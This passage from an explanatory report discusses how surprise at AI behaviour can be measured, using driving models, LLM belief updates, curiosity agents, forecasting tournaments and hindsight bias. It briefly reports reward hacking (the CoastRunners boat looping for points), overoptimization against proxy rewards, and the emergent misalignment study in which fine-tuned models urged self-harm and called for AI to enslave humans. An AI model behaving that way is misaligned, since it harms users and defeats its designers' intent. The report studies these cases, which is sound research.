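In the experiments with dots, urns and pulses, researchers could calculate what participants ought to expect because they controlled nearly everything participants knew about the task. But designers bring to a new system years of experience that no ideal observer can reconstruct. The participants also knew every kind of outcome in advance. In the urn experiments, for example, they knew they would see a ball. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about how people react to an outcome they had never thought of. For such an outcome, the designer's score depends on the probability the designer gave to "anything else".

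The distinction between unlikely events and events that change beliefs seems more likely to carry over, because it appears in eye movements, pupils and brain activity, and in tasks about both place and time. This is a reason to report surprisal and Bayesian surprise separately instead of looking for a single correct measure. The finding about explanations probably carries over as well, since reading a story with an odd ending is quite like reading a report of what an AI system did. It affects how surprising designers will say a behaviour was when someone asks them. The CoastRunners loop takes one sentence to explain, and Foster and Keane's theory predicts that once the designers had that explanation, they would have rated the loop as less surprising than before, even if they had originally given it one chance in a thousand. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one had expected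 a result, would push their ratings the same way.

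## Experiments that score behaviour against a learned model

Few designers write down a forecast before a system runs, so researchers who want to quantify surprise usually train a model to stand in for the designer, or use an existing one, and calculate surprise from its probabilities. How much these scores reveal about a designer depends on the experiment's setup.

### Unexpected driving

Waymo, a self-driving car company, has a model that predicts where nearby road users will go. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) used it in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* to score the manoeuvres of other vehicles. The model, which learned from recorded traffic, uses the lanes, traffic lights and recent movements to predict several weighted paths for each vehicle, with a normal distribution around the vehicle's position at each later moment. They combined these weighted distributions into one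 distribution over position and calculated four measures from it.

Two of the measures compare a vehicle's actual position with the forecast made one second earlier. For surprisal, the researchers had to divide the road into cells, and the score rises without limit as the cells shrink. Surprisal is also above zero for the most likely outcome, so perfectly ordinary driving gets a positive score. They designed Residual Information to avoid both problems by subtracting the surprisal of the most likely outcome:

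residual information(x) = log₂ [ max P(y) / P(x) ]

In the boat race, this gives 0 bits for finishing, 2.06 for crashing, 4.28 for C and 7.20 for D, the same ranking as surprisal. Cell size no longer matters, but the measure still depends on the choice of coordinates because it compares densities at two different points.

The other two measures compare an older and a newer forecast of the same moment. Dinparastdjadid and her co-authors call the KL divergence of the newer forecast relative to the older one "Bayesian surprise". However, it compares predicted positions instead of weights on hypotheses and is closer to postdictive surprise. It can detect hard braking early, because braking changes the forecast before the car's position has changed much.

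This divergence also responds to news that nobody would find surprising. A car on a motorway has its indicator on, and the driver behind thinks it may change lanes or may have left the indicator on by mistake. Either way, the forecast will soon change a great deal. The researchers added a fourth measure, antithesis surprise, to ignore such cases. It sums p_new × log₂(p_new/p_old) only over outcomes that had positive excess surprisal under the old forecast and have since become more likely. Some invented figures show the effect:

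| | Old forecast | After the car drifts sideways | After it starts to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Changes lane | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Brakes hard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence, new relative to old (bits) | | 1.02 | 4.10 |
| Antithesis surprise (bits) | | 0 | 4.21 |

The researchers tried all four measures on two recorded events. In the first, a car suddenly cut in front of a neighbouring car. In the second, a car stopped abruptly during a right turn. Surprisal showed its unwanted floor, most clearly in the braking event, and antithesis surprise was zero more often than the KL divergence, as intended. A longer gap between the two forecasts gave higher peaks that began earlier. Forecasting only 0.2 seconds ahead gave the highest peak in one event and the lowest in the other.

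The researchers demonstrated their measures on two events chosen because they looked surprising, so the results don't show how often the measures would raise false alarms. They also didn't ask drivers how surprised they were. They point out that real drivers ignore surprises that don't affect them, such as a sudden stop on a parallel road, so the measures would need a filter for relevance.

Traffic researchers also use surprise for other purposes. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, by Engström, Liu and colleagues, predates the 2023 paper and uses surprise to decide when to start timing a driver's reaction, since real conflicts often have no obvious starting signal. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) measures how far a model's predicted paths for other vehicles would shift if events departed from their normal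 course. A Chalmers thesis, *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, replaces the learned model with a simpler one based on the laws of motion and investigates whether surprise adds anything to standard measures, such as time to collision, when cars cut in on highways.

Waymo's researchers suggest scoring self-driving cars in the same way. In a summary of *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid (2023) says that avoiding surprise is generally important for aligning AI with its users. A car's score would estimate how unexpected its driving is to someone familiar with ordinary traffic. If the car's engineers programmed it to brake earlier than people do, early braking would score highly without surprising them.

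### A language model's beliefs before and after evidence

A language model can answer questions about almost anything, so researchers can ask it directly what it expects. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that searches scientific datasets for surprising findings. The team, mainly from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the observer and measured its surprise as follows:

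1. The system proposes an experiment on the dataset and a hypothesis that predicts the result.
2. It asks GPT-4o 30 separate times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the result, and counts the yes answers.
3. It writes and runs code for the experiment, and checks the analysis.
4. It asks the same question 30 more times, now with the result in the prompt.
5. It turns the first count into a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each degree of belief from 0 to 1 is. It then updates that curve with the second count.
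6. It calculates the KL divergence of the updated curve relative to the first, and calls the finding surprising if the average belief has reached or crossed 0.5.

If k of the first 30 answers are yes, the first curve is Beta(1 + k, 31 − k). Suppose 24 of the 30 answers are yes before the experiment and 3 of another 30 are yes afterwards. The average belief falls from 25/32, or 0.78, to 28/62, or 0.45, so the finding counts as surprising. Its Bayesian surprise is about 10.9 bits.

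That figure depends heavily on how many times the system questions GPT-4o. With 300 questions in each round, the Bayesian surprise would be about 111 bits, even if the proportions of yes answers stayed the same. This is because the system treats each answer as new evidence, although all 30 come from one model given the same result. The yes-or-no verdict is less sensitive to the number of questions, since it depends only on whether the average is above or below 0.5.

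Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. A tree search that divided its effort between promising and untried lines of enquiry found 5 to 29 per cent more surprising results than other search methods. Surprise here means the model's own surprise, which the search was designed to maximise. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the tree search did no better than a simpler greedy search.

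They also compared the model's surprise with people's, using 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets and three annotators for each. People were surprised by 67 per cent of the findings that the system selected for Bayesian surprise (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 71). The figure fell to 11 per cent when the system instead searched for findings that GPT-4o labelled surprising when prompted directly. It was 15 per cent for findings labelled interesting and 21 per cent for those labelled useful. Comparing the model's answers before and after the evidence therefore identified findings that surprised people much more often than prompting it for a direct judgement did.

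There are two reasons to be cautious about the 67 per cent figure. Agarwal and colleagues call the annotators domain experts, but they recruited them through Prolific, an online platform, and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad technical field, so many could have been rating findings far from their own subject. They also report separate rates of 64, 66 and 62 per cent for annotators with different levels of familiarity with the dataset. All three are below the overall rate, which is impossible if the overall rate is a simple average of them, and they don't explain the difference.

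The survey it describes asks people only once how strongly they believe each hypothesis, so it seems to measure whether the result contradicted what they thought, without checking whether the evidence changed their minds. GPT-4o's score required both a prior opinion and a change in that opinion.

In February 2026 the team published several revisions. They had noticed that a model with a moderate belief tends to give the same yes-or-no answer nearly every time, which makes it look more certain than it is. The new version offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and lets the model decline to comment, which distinguishes ignorance from conflicting evidence. It also replaces the KL divergence with the change in average belief, scaled by the largest change possible under the chosen settings, so the current system is no longer guided by Bayesian surprise in the strict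 sense.

The revision also gives a reason for the explicit update in step 5. GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan averaged 0.96. After it read 25 statements in favour and 25 against, the average fell to 0.51, as if the earlier belief had no influence. The explicit update gave 0.74. The drop to 0.51 shows that, for at least one hypothesis, the model doesn't combine old beliefs with new evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. But if the 50 statements cancel out, Bayes' theorem would leave the belief at 0.96, so 0.74 is also hard to justify.

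A designer could also give a probability for a claim about the system before and after a test, without having to answer 30 times. The 67 per cent agreement doesn't show that GPT-4o could answer for the designer, because a third of the findings that surprised the model didn't surprise the annotators, and all the findings were about existing datasets. Agarwal and colleagues expect models' knowledge to approach people's as the models improve, but the reading experiments suggest that a model can become less like a human observer as it becomes more knowledgeable.

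### The noisy television

AutoDiscovery searches for surprise because surprising findings may be useful. Designers of reinforcement learning agents had the same idea much earlier. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for errors in its own predictions, so that it would explore what it didn't yet understand. This works in a world without randomness, but fails when the agent can find something that is always unpredictable. For example, it can collect reward forever by watching television static, because it can never predict the next picture.

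*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

Baldi's white snow paradox describes the same situation, and an agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise would soon stop earning reward from the static. Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Other researchers restricted the agent's predictions to things its actions could affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this restriction fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the static.

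*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tries to separate noise from novelty by letting the agent's model use information about the outcome that only becomes available afterwards. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) compares agents that seek prediction error with agents that seek a change in belief, measured as a KL divergence. In the *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely when there was noise. Rewarding the drop in prediction error after a single learning step was also unreliable, because the error can fall by chance even where there is nothing to learn.

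The 2018 study also notes that predictable events can look as unpredictable as the random television if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple, or its view of the world is incomplete. Anyone scoring an AI system against a stand-in model faces this problem. If the stand-in keeps giving a boat's turns a high surprisal, the boat may be erratic or the stand-in may be bad at predicting boats. The score alone doesn't show which, and neither would mean that the designer was surprised. One check is to train the stand-in on more of the same behaviour. If the surprisal falls, at least some of it came from what the stand-in hadn't yet learned.

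### Surprise as a change in what can be learned

*Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) draws on cases like the television to argue more broadly that surprise should measure progress in learning, and that existing measures mostly detect deviations. Its argument against surprisal is the same as Baldi's, but uses a dartboard on which every point is equally likely instead of the white snow.

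They object to Bayesian surprise for a different reason. As data accumulate, each new observation changes an observer's beliefs less. Samuel Ting discovered the J particle, which lasted much longer than others of its class. A physicist who had averaged thousands of earlier lifetimes would hardly change that average after one more observation, so its Bayesian surprise would be tiny. The criticism is fair if the physicist's only hypotheses concern the average. If the physicist had also assigned a small probability to the existence of an unknown kind of particle, one long lifetime could raise that probability sharply.

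Their alternative concerns a system with inputs x and outputs y. Mutual information, I(x; y), is the average amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information surprise is the change in its estimated value when m new observations join the first n:

MIS = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

The observer reacts only if the change falls outside a band whose limits are, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

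log(m + n) − log n ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) × log(m + n)/(m + n)

A rise above the band means that inputs have become more informative about outputs. Wang and colleagues call this enlightenment, and they call a fall below the band frustration. They tested the measure on a simple rule, where the output is the remainder when the input is divided by 10. The observer started with 100 observations of inputs between 0 and 30, and then received six kinds of new data.

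| New observations | Result |
|---|---|
| Inputs from 30 to 100, same rule | Inside the band |
| Input 7, output 7, repeated 100 times | Below |
| Inputs from 30 to 100, random outputs | Below |
| Inputs up to 500, each far from earlier ones | Above |
| Correct outputs after 100 random ones | Above |
| A different rule for inputs above 30 | Above |

Surprisal and postdictive surprise, which the researchers used to represent the Bayesian family, fluctuated without a clear pattern. The comparison may be unfair to both measures because they relied on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes outputs vary smoothly with inputs, while the remainder rule drops from 9 to 0 every ten steps. This mismatch probably caused some of the fluctuation.

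In a more realistic test, ten mobile sensors tracked simulated pollution on a 50-by-50 grid as new sources appeared over time. The researchers used mutual information surprise to adjust four existing strategies for choosing where to measure and to discard outdated data. Average errors fell by 24 to 76 per cent. Without mutual information surprise, the same strategies did worse even with 25 measurements per step instead of 10. This is good evidence that the measure helps a machine learn in changing conditions. Wang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in August 2026.

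It is much weaker as a measure of designers' surprise, because it doesn't take anyone's expectations into account. Seeing the same correct answer 100 times falls below the band and counts as a surprise, even though designers would expect it. The band is also too wide for a short list of outcomes. In the earlier example of the team with records of 200 boats, the type of reward carried about 0.19 bits of information about circling. Suppose the team trains 20 more boats, and all ten rewarded for targets circle while none of the other ten do. The mutual information rises by 0.04 bits. With ρ at 0.1, as in the paper's tests, the band extends about 0.4 bits on either side of its centre, so the measure detects no surprise. Yet the team had expected only about four of the ten boats rewarded for targets to circle, and would have put the probability of all ten circling at about one in 10,000. The theorem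 behind the band assumes far more possible outcomes than observations, but a designer's list usually has far fewer outcomes than observations.

### Strange inputs that look familiar

The television made uninteresting events look surprising, but a model can also make the opposite error and assign lower surprisal to unfamiliar data than to its own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave higher probability densities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so anyone using surprisal to detect unfamiliar images would have ranked the house numbers as more ordinary.

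A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, 100 tosses have an average surprisal of 46.9 bits. The most probable sequence, 100 heads, has a surprisal of only 15.2 bits, but its chance of occurring is about one in 38,000. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues argue that familiar inputs should resemble the typical sequences rather than the most probable one. Their test therefore flags inputs whose probability is unusually high or unusually low. In this report's terms, an excess surprisal of −31.7 bits is as suspicious as a large positive one. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several, but not all, of the hard cases from 2018. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that the error is most likely when the unfamiliar data are simpler than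 the training data.

AI systems can also fail in simple ways. A boat that parks at the starting line looks almost the same in every frame, and a model trained on videos of races might well assign those frames a higher probability than frames of a race. The designers would be astonished, because their list of outcomes concerns what the boat achieves, whereas an image model's probabilities depend mostly on details such as the texture of the water. A model used as a stand-in for the designers can therefore be trained on the same data they have and still give quite different probabilities from theirs.

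### Distance from a reference model and loss of quality

Developers who train a language model against a reward model can measure how much training has changed it by the KL divergence of the trained model from the initial one. This divergence is the average extra surprisal per answer for an observer who expects the initial model's answers. So, in addition to the theoretical bounds on harm, researchers have measured how a kind of unexpectedness relates to quality in at least one setting.

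Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model, the proxy, to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model. At first the gold score rose, but beyond some distance it fell, even though the models were still improving by the proxy's standard. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

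R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the change in quality is as follows:

| KL divergence (nats) | 5 | 20 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in gold score | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.11 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero. It falls back to zero when the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, whatever α and β are. A model 5 nats from its starting point can therefore be about as good as one 40 nats away, so the distance alone doesn't show whether training has helped.

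Reinforcement learning took more divergence than best-of-n sampling to raise the gold score, and also more to lower it. At a given divergence, adding a divergence penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold standard, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak must also depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the proxy, and investigates how developers should adjust the permitted divergence to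 that number. A limit that suits one reward model may therefore be too loose for another.

The initial model's probabilities are a poor measure of what the developers expect, because they train the model to get different answers. They expect some divergence, and anyone who has seen these curves also expects quality to fall if training goes on too long. To a developer who has seen them, a decline at 80 nats would have low surprisal, however improbable the individual answers would have been under the initial model.

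## Forecasts recorded before the result was known

An investigator doesn't need a stand-in model if somebody wrote down what they expected before the result was known. Most recorded forecasts come from outsiders rather than designers, but they are better evidence than later recollections, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely they had thought it was.

### Hindsight bias

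The standard demonstration of this tendency is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an extra final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

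Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent, which lowers its surprisal from 1.57 bits to 0.81. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, telling people an outcome raised the average probability they gave it. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

Doubling the odds of an unlikely outcome lowers its surprisal by almost one bit. The boat designer gave C (scoring points without finishing) a probability of 0.03975. Doubling the odds of C would raise the probability to 0.076 and cut the surprisal from 4.65 bits to 3.71.

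In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read the outcome to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of other students who didn't, and the rise was 8.7 points. An investigator who reads a report of what an AI system did and tries to work out what its designers expected has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

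Part of such a rise can be sensible learning. After watching the boat score points without finishing, its designer is right to give that outcome a probability of 0.62 in the next race, but would be mistaken to report 0.62 as the forecast for the first race.

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested whether people misremember their own forecasts after learning the result. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The proportion was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months.

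For events that students believed had happened, a line through the typical answers was

recalled probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

with both in percentage points. An event that a student had given 10 per cent would therefore come back as about 58 per cent, and its surprisal would drop from 3.32 bits to 0.79. The line is probably least reliable for unlikely events, since few of them happened. But the recalled figures as a whole implied that the students had seldom been very surprised, while their original forecasts showed otherwise.

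FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's estimates follow a normal distribution, this means about 65 per cent of those who know an outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. The bias is probably real, but it varies too much for anyone to correct a particular designer's memory by subtracting a fixed amount.

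According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight bias could, in the extreme case, produce "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". A team would then remember its earlier systems as having behaved much as expected, and so would assign too low a probability to "anything else" when forecasting the next system's behaviour.

### Forecasts of research results

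Economists have built a system for collecting forecasts before results are known. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, observed that researchers often judge a new result by how surprising it is, yet had no systematic way to record what people believed before a study or how their beliefs changed afterwards. Such a record would be especially useful when a study finds no effect. If experts expected a training scheme to raise employment by 8 percentage points and a well-run trial found no change, the forecasts would show that the result contradicted what experts believed. Without them, journals might dismiss the result as a failure to find anything.

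The three economists set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post a survey about a study they plan to run. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* says each survey takes 5 to 15 minutes and that most forecasters are academics, though some researchers also want forecasts from policymakers or members of the public. Researchers can wait for their results before looking at the forecasts, or look at them first and add measurements where forecasters are most uncertain. The platform reports 150 studies and 76,313 predictions.

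In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but their average forecast was quite a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the study's field made no difference, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Some people did consistently well across studies.

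These findings can help decide whose beliefs to score when a design team disagrees. A team that wants its best-informed member's forecast should probably choose that person by past accuracy, since specialist knowledge and confidence were poor guides among social scientists. Averaging the team's forecasts may be better still. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which 208 experts predicted how 15 treatments would affect people's effort. The average forecast beat 96 per cent of the individual ones, and the forecasters had not foreseen how accurate they would be.

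If a forecast is a single number, such as 8 percentage points, a reader can calculate its absolute error but not the surprisal of the result. To calculate surprisal in bits, researchers have to ask forecasters how probable they think each of several ranges of results is.

### Four forecasts about AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked the 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for probabilities. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The participants were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

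Four of these concerned tests of AI systems. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the surprisals can be calculated from these probabilities.

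| Outcome | Experts | Surprisal (bits) | Superforecasters | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 2.22 | 9.3% | 3.43 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 2.00 | 7.2% | 3.80 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 1.20 | 20.1% | 2.31 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 3.54 | 2.3% | 5.44 |

For the olympiad, the superforecasters' surprisal is −log₂ 0.023, or 5.44 bits, and the experts' is −log₂ 0.086, or 3.54 bits. Subtracting the entropy of each group's yes-or-no forecast, 0.16 bits for the superforecasters and 0.42 for the experts, barely changes the comparison, leaving excess surprisals of 5.28 and 3.12 bits.

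A single 5.44-bit result is weak evidence against a forecaster, since someone who gives 2.3 per cent to each of 43 events should expect about one to happen. All four results together are stronger evidence. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' surprisals would add up to 14.98 bits, equivalent to a chance of about one in 32,000. They almost certainly weren't independent, because faster progress in AI would raise all four scores. If the olympiad gold could only have happened if the other three results also did, the joint probability would be 2.3 per cent and the total only 5.44 bits. The tournament's figures don't show where the total lies between these two values.

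Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The two groups had almost the same accuracy across the questions, although individual forecasters in both failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours such rules. Researchers could compare a designer's forecast with the same two rules with almost no extra work.

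The 5.44 bits measure how unexpected the result was to a group of outsiders in 2022, not to the designers of the gold-medal systems. The forecasters were predicting what anyone's system might achieve almost three years later, before the gold-medal systems existed. A team that had tested its system on earlier olympiad papers in the spring of 2025 might have thought gold quite likely.

### The emergent misalignment survey

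A survey about *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025, later published in *Nature*) comes closer to the kind of surprise that worries safety researchers. Betley and colleagues further trained language models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, including by encouraging users to harm themselves and declaring that AI should enslave humans. The effect was especially strong in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

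*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reports that Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing and that the responses showed the result was highly unexpected. Surveying before publication avoids hindsight bias in the answers, provided the respondents had not heard about the result. The team already knew the result by then, so hindsight bias could still affect its account of its own expectations.

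The words "highly unexpected" can't be converted into bits. One expert might use them for an outcome with a probability of one in 20 (a surprisal of 4.32 bits) and another for an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000 (9.97 bits).

The follow-up study calls the survey result evidence of an alarming gap in the understanding of model alignment, meaning how well models' behaviour matches what people want. That reading is reasonable if the experts had a good description of the experiment, because experts who understood how training on bad code affects a model would presumably have expected the result. Without a good description, they could have failed to predict it because they didn't know what the researchers did.

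### Developers' forecasts of their own models

OpenAI made some forecasts as a designer when it trained GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the team predicted the model's final loss on text it had not seen. The team trained smaller models by the same method and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the amount of computing, L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Soon after GPT-4's training began, the team extended the curve to the full amount, and the final loss closely matched the prediction.

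Before training ended, the team also recorded predictions for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. According to the report, some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did much better.

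These predictions gave a single value without a range, so they can be used to calculate an error but not a surprisal. An invented example shows how much the range matters. A team predicts that its model will solve 70 per cent of the problems, and it solves 64 per cent. If the forecast was a normal distribution centred on 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the result has 2.89 bits more surprisal than the most likely score. With a standard deviation of 6 points, it has only 0.72 bits more. These differences are values of residual information, a measure that Waymo's researchers proposed for driving.

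A low error in forecasting the loss is also weak evidence that a team can predict the model's behaviour. The loss is an average over a very large amount of text, so a team could predict it to two decimal places and still be surprised by what the model does when a user asks for advice.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to forecast particular kinds of bad behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will respond to each of a limited number of test questions in a specified harmful way, such as by helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities tends to increase in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so the team can estimate the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many questions.

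This method produces probabilities, so in principle a developer could record the probability of a behaviour before releasing a model and calculate the behaviour's surprisal afterwards. But the developer has to name the behaviour first, because the method gives no probability for "anything else". Good's count of kinds seen only once gives an estimate of that probability.

### How people generalise from what a model has done

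Most people who predict an AI system's behaviour do so informally, by seeing it succeed or fail at one thing and guessing how it will do at another. For *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people making such guesses from one question to another, across 79 tasks from two sets of test questions.

People's generalisations were regular enough for a statistical model to predict, but they did not always match how the language models performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable language models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes led people to trust them with questions they then got wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux offer an explanation in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). They found that people treat an AI system's failure at a task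 humans find easy as strong evidence that it is bad at everything, though the failure may be much weaker evidence than people assume.

A designer could be surprised for the same reason. Someone who sees a boat take 50 difficult corners well may assume it is trying to finish the race, because a human driver who steered that well probably would be. The surprise then comes from a rule of thumb about people, which the designer may not have noticed using and would be unlikely to list as a hypothesis.

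### Beliefs about hypotheses before and after

All the AI forecasts so far give at most a probability for each outcome, which is not enough to calculate Bayesian surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project that came closer by also recording how people expected their beliefs about a hypothesis to change. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds, and said how likely they would consider a catastrophe if each event happened and if it didn't.

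The first four rows below give the institute's illustrative figures for an informative crux for each side. The two participants have different cruxes. The last three rows are calculated from those figures, taking the later belief relative to the earlier one.

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe at the start | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux event | 20% | 20% |
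| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Surprisal of the event (bits) | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Bayesian surprise if it happens (bits) | 0.178 | 0.025 |
| Bayesian surprise if it doesn't (bits) | 0.008 | 0.003 |

For the worried participant, the event's Bayesian surprise is 0.062 × log₂(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 × log₂(0.938/0.75), or 0.178 bits. The event was chosen for its power to change her mind, yet its Bayesian surprise is less than a tenth of its surprisal. Finding out whether the event happens would give her 0.042 bits on average, about 5 per cent of the 0.81 bits she would gain by finding out whether the catastrophe happens. For the sceptic, the share is about 9 per cent. Both figures fit the institute's description of such cruxes as 5 to 10 per cent as informative as an oracle.

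McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, used interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 questions of this kind. Eight superforecasters, a small sample, then gave conditional forecasts for the questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average question with an answer due in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The approach would also suit a designer choosing which tests to run on a new system.

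A conditional forecast records how people plan to change their minds, and they may not follow that plan. Most of the 2023 project's questions won't be answered until 2030, so nobody can yet compare the planned changes with the actual ones. A study of policymakers gives reason to doubt that they will match. Vivalt describes it in The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*. She and Aidan Coville collected policymakers' forecasts to see how research results affected their beliefs, and found that the policymakers responded more to good news than to bad and ignored how uncertain the results were.

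None of these studies recorded the beliefs of an AI system's designers about how it worked both before and after a result. The conditional method would make this fairly easy. Before the race, the boat's designer could give probabilities for three of the four outcomes, then say how strongly they would believe in a loophole after each of the four. This takes seven numbers, as many as the original table of hypotheses. The designer's initial belief in a loophole is the average of the four conditional beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Asking the designer again after the race would show whether the result changed their belief as much as they had predicted.

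## Reports of AI behaviour that surprised its developers

Developers have published many accounts of systems that surprised them, but these are weaker evidence than recorded forecasts because developers write them after seeing the results and choose which results to report. They also rarely say how likely they had thought the behaviour was, so readers usually can't calculate a score. The best-known exception is a move in a board game.

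### Move 37

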